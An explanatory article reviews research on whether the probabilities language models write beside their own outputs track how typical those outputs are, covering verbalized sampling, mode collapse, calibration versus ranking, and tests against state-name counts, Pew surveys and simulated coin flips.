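# Language models' stated probabilities for their own outputs: whether they track typicality and whether they can filter generated text

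## What does a model's stated probability for its own output claim to measure?

A stated probability is a number that a language model writes next to its own output to estimate how likely that output is. Research papers mostly call it a verbalized probability. Some programs use these numbers to discard predictable text. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had a small OpenAI model propose ideas for sustainable packaging and estimate the chance that another language model would produce each one. In their example, the model gave a "smart water bottle" a probability of 0.45 and a shipping container whose walls of compressed farm waste decompose into fertilizer a probability of 0.03. The program discards every idea at 0.10 or above, so it drops the bottle and keeps the container.

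The filter is meant to reduce repetition. When Lingo and Chhajer sent a model the same request for exam questions 200 times, each time in a fresh conversation, 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. Researchers call this mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although many would be acceptable. Discarding the predictable ideas helps only if the probabilities 0.45 and 0.03 indicate how ordinary the two ideas are, and "ordinary" has a definite meaning only relative to a specified set of outputs.

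### Token probabilities and written numbers

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

The same figures yield a probability for a whole output. Multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

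P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Every term also depends on the prompt. If "smart" had a probability of 0.2 as the opening token, "water" 0.1 after it and "bottle" 0.9 after both, the phrase would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A description of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, even though every token in it was likely.

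The model writes the "0.45" beside the water bottle as text, so the software draws its digits from the token probabilities as it would draw any word. No step multiplies the earlier probabilities and copies out the product. Training may have produced a network whose written numbers rise and fall with the product, or one that writes the sort of number that usually appears in that context. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) treats the written number and the product as separate measurements, and notes that the written number may reflect rounding or habits of instruction-following.

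The product would also be the wrong thing to copy, because the packaging prompt asks about a concept, which can be worded in many ways. In Dixon's medical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same judgement. One prompt gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the sum stays at 0.60. Adding the probabilities of two phrases is easy, but nobody can list every wording of a packaging idea. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give this as one reason why free text has no ready-made probability. They add that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, and that sampling settings and post-training (the later training that makes a model follow instructions and match human preferences) distort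 the token probabilities.

The level of detail in a concept's description also affects its probability. "A container made of farm waste" covers more possible outputs than "a container with compressed walls that turn into fertilizer", so it must be at least as probable. Some of the gap between 0.45 and 0.03 may come from the length of the description.

### Typical is not the same as correct

Most research on models' stated probabilities concerns a different quantity, the chance that an answer is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used the term "verbalized probability" in this sense in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state a confidence, such as 61%, after each answer to an arithmetic question, and scored that confidence against whether the answer was correct.

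A confidence score and a typicality score can differ widely for the same answer. For example, one of their questions is to name any prime number below 208. Both 7 and 193 are correct, so a good confidence score is close to 1 for either. But if the model answers 7 in a third of all runs and 193 almost never, a typicality score should be high for 7 and low for 193. An answer can also be typical but wrong, like the count of two Rs in "strawberry" that Hu and colleagues use as an example.

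Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in a claim, which should track how often such claims are correct, from a distribution over valid outputs, which should track a reference distribution that someone has to choose. Typicality is therefore how ordinary an output is relative to a named reference set.

Typicality can vary while correctness stays fixed. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality by the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigned to the response.

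Results about correctness therefore apply only partly to typicality, and they also conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that disagree on whether stated confidence or token probabilities better predict whether an answer is correct. It finds that which one predicts better can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

### Typical of what?

Researchers have used at least six reference sets.

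| Reference set | An output is typical if |
|---|---|
| The model's own repeated samples | the model gives it often when the same prompt runs many times (own-sampling frequency) |
| The training text | it occurs often in a large body of text that stands in for the training data (corpus frequency) |
| A base model's likelihood | a model trained only to predict text assigns it a high probability |
| Other models' answers | many other models give it in reply to the same prompt |
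| Human judgement | many people give it, or people rate it a good example of its kind |
| A set of embeddings | it lies close to the average of the set |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Lingo and Chhajer used one network that produces 1,536 numbers per text and another that produces 384. They report that "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" have nearly identical embeddings despite using different words. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow from a common origin, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The centroid of a set of ideas is the average of their embeddings, calculated separately for each position in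 the list, and an idea's centroid distance is the cosine distance between its embedding and the centroid. An idea with a small centroid distance counts as typical, though this doesn't establish that people would call it ordinary.

Human judgement can mean a count or a rating. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) uses counts, and defines a word's strength as a response to a cue as its share of all the responses people gave to that cue. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected ratings in the 1970s, in which people rated a robin as a typical bird and an orange as a typical fruit. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitized Rosch's ratings and a later collection, which together cover 1,049 items.

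An output can be typical of one set and rare in another. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to pick a word, in most cases eight times each. "Serendipity" made up 372 of the 816 answers (46%), yet it ranked only 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words the models gave. When asked for a vegetable, models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is about three times as common a word. The answer models gave most often was also the most frequent of their answers in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. Within most categories, however, Parikh found a modest positive correlation between a word's corpus frequency and how often models chose it.

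The gap is even wider in stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models. The name "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of them, at about 900 times its rate in contemporary novels. "Elara" appeared in 13.1%, compared with 3 of 272,600 stories by human writers on Reddit. A name that one model overuses can be rare in another's stories. "Mara" accounts for more than 10,000 of every million words from GPT-5.4-Mini, but fewer than one in a million from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

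A filter would let the name "Elias" through if the stated probability tracked its frequency in novels, which is low, but would stop it if the probability tracked how often language models use it, which is high. The packaging prompt asks about "another LLM", so its 0.45, read literally, is an estimate of how other models would answer, and counts like Parikh's come closest to measuring that.

A stated probability can be accurate for one distribution and inaccurate for another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 0.70 and B with 0.30. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. This was easier because the prompt had supplied those numbers, which match the instruction but not the model's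 behaviour. A stated probability can also match the model's behaviour but not the text it is compared with. New York is the most frequent state name in RedPajama, a large collection of web text, but Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet gave California about 95% of the time when simply asked to name a US state. A stated probability of 0.95 for California would therefore be accurate for the model's answers but not for the web text.

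### Right numbers and right order

For a given reference set, a model's stated probabilities can be right in two senses. Calibration means that they match actual frequencies. Lin and colleagues define it for correctness, so that 90% of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 90% are correct. For typicality, outputs with a stated probability of 0.45 should each make up, on average, 45% of the reference set. Ranking ability requires only that more typical outputs get higher scores, whatever the scores are.

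A model's scores can be calibrated without ranking its outputs correctly, and vice versa. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model could give every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error would be zero, but its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, if a model states probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 for four outputs whose true frequencies are 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01, it ranks them correctly even though every number is too high. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward for calibrated confidence, its calibration error fell but its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones did not improve.

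A filter only keeps or discards each output, so it needs only their relative order. With the four outputs above, a threshold of 0.40 removes the two common ones and keeps the two rare ones, and perfectly calibrated probabilities could do no better. Lingo and Chhajer concede that their model's probabilities are not calibrated in an absolute sense, but hold that the relative ordering is reliable and suffices for filtering.

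The argument is sound, but it requires a threshold suited to the numbers the model actually writes. A threshold of 0.10, chosen because one in ten sounds rare, would discard all four outputs in the example. The model must also use the scale consistently across calls. If it writes generally higher numbers in one batch than in another, a fixed threshold treats equally typical ideas differently. The claim that the ordering is reliable also needs evidence.

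Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures ranking ability against a yardstick with many values, such as a frequency or a centroid distance. It replaces each value with its rank and compares the two sets of ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outputs and d the difference between an output's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Against centroid distance, a good stated probability gives a negative ρ, because typical outputs should have high probabilities and small distances. Squaring ρ gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. For most of the 40-odd models whose embeddings Shani and colleagues compared with human typicality ratings, ρ was below 0.2, which corresponds to less than 4%.

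When scores are checked against a yes-or-no label, such as typical or untypical, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). Here it is the chance that a randomly drawn typical output has a higher score than a randomly drawn untypical one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. Suppose two typical outputs have scores of 0.45 and 0.20, and two untypical ones have 0.30 and 0.03. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the measure for this reason, since the confidence that models report is often on the wrong scale.

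A model may write the same probability for many outputs, and no threshold can separate outputs that share a number. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that stated confidence clustered at a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. Those scores estimated correctness. Typicality scores need not cluster at high values, because the probabilities of several distinct answers cannot all be high if they sum to at most 1. Typicality scores can still cluster at other values, though.

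## How are these probabilities elicited, and why might they carry information?

Verbalized sampling is a method of prompting a model for several responses together with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues designed it to counter mode collapse and published it in October 2025. Their paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In a blog post about the method, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the same joke when asked for one about coffee.

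### The prompt

In the basic version, the model receives a prompt for k responses, usually five, and returns a list of texts, each followed by a probability. The prompt defines this probability as the estimated chance, from 0.0 to 1.0, of the response given the input, "relative to the full distribution". Collecting N responses takes N/k calls. For poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task, five at a time. For questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", they requested 20 at a time. A larger k gave more varied responses but lowered their quality.

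The prompt can also tell the model to sample randomly from the full distribution, or to give only responses whose probability is below a threshold such as 0.10. In two longer versions of the method, the model either reasons step by step before it answers or produces its responses over several turns of a conversation.

The phrase "full distribution" doesn't specify a reference set, and an illustration in Zhang and colleagues' conference submission shows why this matters. Five direct requests for a coffee joke all return the one about the coffee that "got mugged". The verbalized sampling prompt returns five other jokes, with probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, which add up to 0.62. That total is far too high as an estimate of how often the model tells these jokes when asked directly, because it told none of them in response to the five direct requests. It might be reasonable for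 some other reference set.

Individual probabilities can also look odd. In the same illustration, California gets 0.25, Alaska 0.17, Maine 0.15, Vermont 0.12 and South Dakota 0.11, which leaves 0.20 for the other 45 states, including Texas and New York. However, stated probabilities averaged over ten runs came close to the states' frequencies in web text.

Each number comes after its text, so it can affect only later entries, which the model generates based on everything it has written so far. A model that treats the numbers as shares of a whole has only 0.58 left after giving California 0.25 and Alaska 0.17. The same response might therefore receive a different number if it were listed first rather than fourth, which would be a problem for a filter that applies one threshold to every entry.

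### Seven definitions of the number

Zhang and colleagues tested seven ways of defining the number in the prompt.

| Wording | What the prompt asks for | A typical response should get |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | how likely the response would be, from 0 to 1 | a high number |
| Explicit | its estimated probability given the input, relative to the full distribution | a high number |
| Relative | a probability that reflects its relative likelihood given the input | a high number |
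| Percentage | its probability relative to the full distribution, from 0% to 100% | a high number |
| Confidence | a score from 0 to 1 for how representative or typical it is compared to the full distribution | a high number |
| Perplexity | the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood of its tokens | a low number |
| Negative log-likelihood | the sum of the negative log probabilities of its tokens | a low number |

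Under the "confidence" wording, the model rates how typical a response is, not how likely it is to be correct. Unlike the probabilities of different responses, these ratings can add up to more than 1, so five equally ordinary jokes could all score 0.9. A threshold of 0.10 that suits one wording may therefore be useless for the other.

The quantities requested in the last two wordings can be calculated from the token probabilities, and they can rank texts differently. For example, the phrase "smart water bottle" might have token probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, while a 100-token description has a probability of 0.9 for each token. The negative log-likelihood is 4.0 for the phrase and 10.5 for the description, so the phrase is the more likely text. The perplexity is 3.8 for the phrase and 1.1 for the description, so the description is more predictable per token. If a model accurately reported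 these quantities, its answers to the two wordings would rank the texts in opposite orders.

Zhang and colleagues compared the wordings on poems and on questions with many right answers, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. No wording was best overall. The basic prompt tended to do best with the explicit wording and the multi-turn version with "confidence", though this varied by model. The researchers used those two wordings in their other experiments.

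For the poems, they measured diversity, calculated as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses, and quality, scored by another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the questions, they measured how many of the right answers appeared, what share of the answers was right, and how closely the answers' frequencies matched those in web text. None of these measures uses the stated probabilities, so the comparison shows which wording leads to better responses but doesn't test whether any wording leads to accurate probabilities.

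### Why training narrows a model's answers

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to ask for probabilities. It starts with preference data, in which people choose between responses and a developer then trains the model to produce the kind they chose. The theory assumes that the reward r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x has three parts:

reward = usefulness + α × log(typicality) + noise

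In the formulas below, r_true(x, y) stands for usefulness and π_ref(y | x) for typicality, which is the probability the base model assigns to the response. The noise depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, people reward familiar text even when it is no more useful.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses in the HelpSteer dataset, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When one response was one standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. They also tested five base models on four other preference datasets. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. In one of those datasets, GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred responses.

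The next step concerns training. A common method maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of this training has a known form:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Substituting the reward turns its second part into an extra power of π_ref, because exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out. This leaves

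π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful responses, only the first factor matters. Suppose β is 0.1. With α at 0.57, γ is then 6.7. If the base model gives one answer twice as often as another, the trained model gives it about 100 times as often (2^6.7). With a stronger penalty of β = 0.5, the ratio would be only about 4 to 1.

The exponent of 6.7 strictly applies only to single-token answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, so the matching exponent for a response of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). At 100 tokens it is about 1.06, which turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into 2.1 to 1. The effect has the same direction for long texts, but the estimate doesn't show that it is large.

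An experiment with Tulu 3, a family of open models with published copies from each stage of training, suggests that preference data only partly explain the loss of diversity. The base model's poems scored 45.4% on a scale where 100% is maximum diversity. When researchers asked for one poem at a time, the score was 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences, so the largest drop came before preference training. Verbalized sampling kept diversity at around 30% throughout.

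Raising probabilities to a power above 1 exaggerates the differences between them but doesn't change their order. If the theory is right, the trained model's token probabilities still rank equally useful answers in the same order as the base model's did. The information a filter needs could therefore survive training, even when the model nearly always gives the same answer. The derivation doesn't show that the probability the model states reflects this information.

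Repeated sampling is a poor way to recover the distribution. Jang and colleagues found that when they instructed models to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls gave the same option. In some cases, the odds of one option over another were more than a million to one. Raising the temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, couldn't close a gap that large within the range the software allows. Asking the model to describe the distribution is therefore an attractive alternative.

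### From one answer to a distribution

To compare prompts, Zhang and colleagues assume that training has collapsed the model completely, so that it always returns the same output for a given prompt. Suppose the base model tells jokes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A prompt for one joke always returns A, which is the most likely joke, or mode, of the base model.
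2. A prompt for a list always returns the same list. If it contains all three jokes and the user picks one at random, each has a chance of one in three. A list can therefore give a uniform distribution at best.
3. A prompt for jokes with probabilities also returns the same list every time, but the numbers can differ. If the model writes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the user picks a joke according to those numbers, the result is exactly the base model's distribution.

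The third result also holds approximately. If every stated number is within ε of the base model's probability, the chance of picking each joke is also within ε of that probability.

The argument shows that stated probabilities could describe the base model's distribution if the model can write them accurately, but it does not show that the model can. If the model wrote 0.2 for A and 0.5 for C, the same reasoning would show that the user's picks follow those wrong numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the probabilities in their proof implicitly means choosing the model's quality.

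The proof also requires the list to contain every possible response, with probabilities that add up to 1. That is feasible for US states but not for jokes. If the probabilities are relative to the full distribution, those for five jokes out of thousands should have a small total. To pick among the five, the user has to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and the rescaled numbers describe only the five jokes on the list.

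An error margin that is small for common answers can also be too large to rank rare outputs reliably, and those are the outputs a filter is meant to find. Suppose two ideas have true probabilities of 0.001 and 0.04, and the model writes 0.05 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Both errors are below 0.05, but the order is reversed.

Models may state probabilities too coarsely to separate such cases. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model, used only eight different values across a whole dataset when stating its confidence that its answers were correct, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the answers. In the same paper, weighting the digits the model could have written by their token probabilities produced finer scores and improved the results without extra compute, but this requires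 access to the token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

There is still reason to expect these probabilities to be somewhat accurate. A base model learns to predict text, which requires learning something about how often things occur in text, and a trained model may be able to report part of what it learned. How much it can report has to be measured.

### Steering the output and filtering it afterwards

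A pipeline can use stated probabilities in two ways. It can steer the model by asking for low-probability responses, which changes what the model writes, or it can filter the finished texts by discarding those with high stated probabilities. Replacing these probabilities with random numbers after the model had finished writing would not affect steering, because the texts would be the same, but it would make the filter discard texts at random.

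Most of the evidence for verbalized sampling is about steering, and much of the gain comes from asking for several responses at once. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' average diversity scores as percentages.

| Task | One response per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

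The plain list achieves about two-thirds of the total gain for poems, three-fifths for stories and nine-tenths for jokes. Human raters saw a larger benefit from the probabilities for stories and poems. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with plain lists and 3.06 with probabilities. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, the plain list again accounted for nearly all of the gain.

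*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from verbalized sampling over a prompt that simply asks for all possible answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, the simple prompt covered 92.8% of the possible answers, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. With Llama 8B, a smaller open model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The prompt's format seems to explain most of GPT-4o's gap, because a version that kept the original format but left out probabilities covered 76.3%.

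Asking a model for a number can change what else it writes. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how probable a statement was, before and after giving them a sentence known to make the statement more or less likely. In one format, the model listed five candidate estimates and gave each a weight. When Jhang did not ask for the weights, the spread of the five estimates fell by about half in two OpenAI models.

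Zhang and colleagues' experiment with thresholds is the clearest case of steering. They instructed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give only responses with a probability below a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 1, which imposes no limit, to 0.001. As intended, the diversity of poems, stories and jokes generally rose as the threshold fell.

On questions with a limited set of right answers, lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. GPT-4.1 covered the most answers at a threshold of around 0.1 and slightly fewer at 0.01. Zhang and colleagues left out thresholds below 0.01 because the models often returned nothing. The share of correct answers peaked at a threshold of 0.9 and gradually declined as the threshold fell.

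These results don't show that the stated probabilities can be used to filter generated text. A request for responses "below 0.001" may work as a request for something unusual, in which case "surprise me" might work just as well. The diversity score also doesn't depend on the stated probabilities, so it would be the same if the most ordinary poem in a set had the lowest one.

Stated probabilities are harder to use as a filter when the prompt also sets a limit on them. A model told to stay below 0.10 can comply by writing 0.08 next to whatever it produces. The number then reflects the instruction as well as any estimate of typicality, and a filter that discards everything at 0.10 or above removes nothing.

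In Jhang's experiment, the weighted average of the five estimates moved further in the right direction than a plain average in 14 of 15 combinations of model and settings, so the weights seem to carry some information about the estimates. But they don't measure how typical a text is, and Jhang had no reference for how far the estimates should move.

Zhang and colleagues also used stated probabilities after generation, in simulated conversations about donating to charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and the program chose one. Two setups best balanced quality and diversity. In one, the prompt asked for five replies and the program chose among them by stated probability. In the other, the model decided how many replies to write and the program chose one at random, without using the stated probabilities.

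## Do stated probabilities match real frequencies when the answers can be counted?

The request "Name a US state" has 50 right answers, and a program can count how often each one occurs in a large body of text. Zhang and colleagues used this request to compare stated probabilities with real frequencies, and their result is the most favourable evidence that the stated probabilities are informative.

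### Fifty states in 900 million documents

Zhang and colleagues searched RedPajama, which holds about 900 million web documents, for the name of every state. They used each state's share of the mentions as its reference frequency. New York had the largest share, followed by California, Washington, Texas and Florida, and South Dakota had the smallest.

They then questioned two 2025 models, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, in three ways. First, they asked for a single state 500 times and counted the answers. Second, they asked for a plain list of all possible answers, which gives every state an equal share of 2%. Third, they asked for all possible responses with a probability for each "relative to the full distribution" and averaged the stated probabilities over ten runs.

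To compare each result with the reference, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is a state's share of the mentions and Q(x) is the share or probability from the model. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose a country had three states with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Stated probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would give a divergence of 0.025, and an even split would give 0.069. If the model named only the first state, the divergence would be infinite, because the formula would divide by zero for the other two.

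| Source of the model's distribution | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 single answers | 16.16 | 14.89 |
| Plain list of all states | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Stated probabilities | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The 16.16 depends heavily on how the calculation handled zeros, so the drop to 0.12 shouldn't be read as a hundredfold improvement. Claude's 500 single answers were California 475 times, Texas 24 times and Ohio once, which leaves the other 47 states with a share of zero. To get a finite result, a program has to replace those zeros with some tiny number, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which one they used. If the missing states account for 85% of the mentions, a replacement of one ten-billionth gives a divergence of about 16, but one millionth gives about 9.

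Another of their results shows how much the zeros affect the divergence. The divergence between the same 500 answers and a uniform distribution was only 0.89. Comparing the answers with an even split across just the three states Claude named gives exactly that value, so the calculation seems to have left out the 47 missing states.

The plain list is a fairer baseline. It includes every state, so none has a probability of zero, and it represents a model that can name the states but has no information about how often people mention them. Stated probabilities reduced the divergence from this baseline by 72% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4.1, so they contain information about frequency. They were also about as uneven as the mentions in RedPajama, with a divergence from a uniform distribution of 0.41 for Claude and 0.35 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for the mentions.

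### Why a filter may do worse

A filter uses one number from one call, whereas this test used the average of ten. Averaging cancels out some of the errors. If a model gave Texas 0.02 in one run and 0.10 in the next, the average of 0.06 could be close to the truth even though neither number was. The KL divergence of an average is never larger than the average of the separate divergences, so single runs did no better than 0.12 or 0.13 on average. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much worse they did.

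The counts are also an imperfect guide to how often people would name each state. A plain search for "Washington" also finds the capital and the first president, which may be why the state ranks ahead of the far more populous Texas and Florida. Searches for "New York" and "Georgia" likewise include the city and the country. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for the two models' training data, which their developers haven't published.

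A good match with the counts doesn't show how a model arrived at its probabilities. People write more about populous states, so a model that simply gave those states higher probabilities would probably also beat the plain list. A baseline built from population figures would show how much the stated probabilities add beyond population size.

Zhang and colleagues call the test a "proof-of-concept" on a simple task. According to Jhang, an appendix to the paper also covers countries and programming languages, and correlates each answer's stated probability with its corpus frequency. Jhang's summary gives no coefficients. A rank correlation would be the most useful evidence for judging a filter.

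In the five-state illustration from Zhang and colleagues' conference submission, the stated probabilities fall from 0.25 for California through Alaska, Maine and Vermont to 0.11 for South Dakota. In RedPajama, these states rank 2nd, 33rd, 35th, 43rd and 50th. The two orders match, although this is a single example that the researchers chose to print. The numbers are far too high for a request that covers all possible responses, since an average state's share is only 0.02.

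A filter with a threshold of 0.10 would discard all five, including the state that appears least often in RedPajama. If the model instead listed all 50 states with probabilities that add up to 1, the same filter could remove at most ten. The prompt's format can therefore determine what a filter removes, even if the model ranks the answers correctly in both cases.

### Survey answers

Opinion polls provide another set of countable answers. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys of US adults by the Pew Research Center, each with a five-point scale of answers, and tested whether GPT-4o could predict the share of people who chose each point. They measured the error by total variation distance:

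TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. It runs from 0 to 1, even when a model never gives one of the answers.

When Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution in a single call, the average distance from Pew's results was 0.22. The verbalized sampling prompt did about as well, at 0.23. They also tried a common way of simulating a survey, in which the model takes the role of many different people. They wrote 100 short personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party, asked each question once per persona and pooled the answers. The distance was 0.46, and drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't reduce it.

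The prompt didn't contain Pew's results, so GPT-4o must have relied on its training. It may have memorized some of the results, because Pew publishes them, or inferred them from more general information about American opinion. Either would count as knowledge of the frequencies, but memorized results wouldn't help with a question that nobody has asked before.

Personas are a weak baseline. When Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, 57 of 100 persona-question combinations produced the same answer every time. They note that almost any added spread brings such a concentrated distribution closer to the truth. An even split across the five options would be the counterpart of the plain list of states, but they don't report its distance from Pew's results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from information about people's opinions and how much from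 spreading the answers out.

In absolute terms, the survey result is similar to the one for states. The total variation distance can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, so the distance between Claude's averaged probabilities for the states and the states' shares in RedPajama was at most 0.25. With an error of that size, some answers could be in the wrong order.

Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also did better when asked for a distribution. On the same 100 questions, their distances were 0.24 to 0.29 when they described the distribution and 0.44 to 0.53 when they answered as personas. On 24 other questions with two to four options, the distances were 0.18 to 0.20 for described distributions and 0.25 to 0.36 for personas.

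*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) had a similar result earlier. According to Jhang's summary, the opinion distributions that models wrote out in words were closer to the population's than those read from the token probabilities. Written numbers can therefore be the better source for estimating a population's opinions, even though the token probabilities determine the model's answers.

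Accuracy varies between questions. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its average distance from Pew's results was 0.34. Answering as personas gave a larger distance on those questions, 0.49. Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check a description's accuracy in advance for a new population without survey data.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's written probabilities with its sampled answers on five artificial distributions, including the 70/30 choice that it could describe but not follow. The written probabilities were an average distance of 0.03 from the target. When the model gave one answer per call, the distance ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across eight versions of the prompt, some of which described the model's bias or included steps for sampling.

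The 0.03 is not evidence of knowledge, because the prompt supplied the targets. It may also be due to chance rather than any error in the written numbers. The researchers drew 200 random answers from the probabilities the model wrote and measured how far those answers were from the target. Even if the probabilities were perfectly correct, chance would produce an average distance of about 0.04.

The failure to sample is more informative, because the model had the right numbers in its prompt and still didn't follow them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure with simulated coins. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was given sets of 100 program-generated flips and asked whether each set came from a coin with a given bias. It was good at rejecting incorrect biases. When it had to produce flips itself from a stated probability, its results often failed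 the same check.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 flips for each. On average, the share of ones differed from the stated probability by 0.16 to 0.21, depending on the model. The prompt's wording made a large difference. For Llama, the error averaged 0.22 when the prompt gave only the probability of a one, and 0.11 when it gave the probability of a zero followed by that of a one.

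Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro roll a fair die 600 times, one roll per call. It rolled a four 297 times and a five 224 times, but never a one. If Gemini stated a probability of one in six for each face, that would be correct for a fair die but far from the frequencies of its own rolls. Many models have this problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that in one test setting, 10 of 11 models failed to reproduce any of the distributions they were supposed to sample from.

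The size of the gap depends on the model, so each model has to be measured separately. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of the total.

Post-training widens the gap. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on artificial distributions, again with one answer per call. The average distance from the target was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned ones. In OLMo 2, an open model family with published copies from each stage, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of post-training.

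Asking for many answers in one call largely removes the gap. When GPT-4o listed 20 draws at once, the lists matched the targets to within 0.05. However, the draws came in nearly the same order in every list, and for the fair coin GPT-4o tended to alternate heads and tails. It was composing a list with the right proportions, which is closer to describing a distribution than to sampling from it.

### One number, two reference sets

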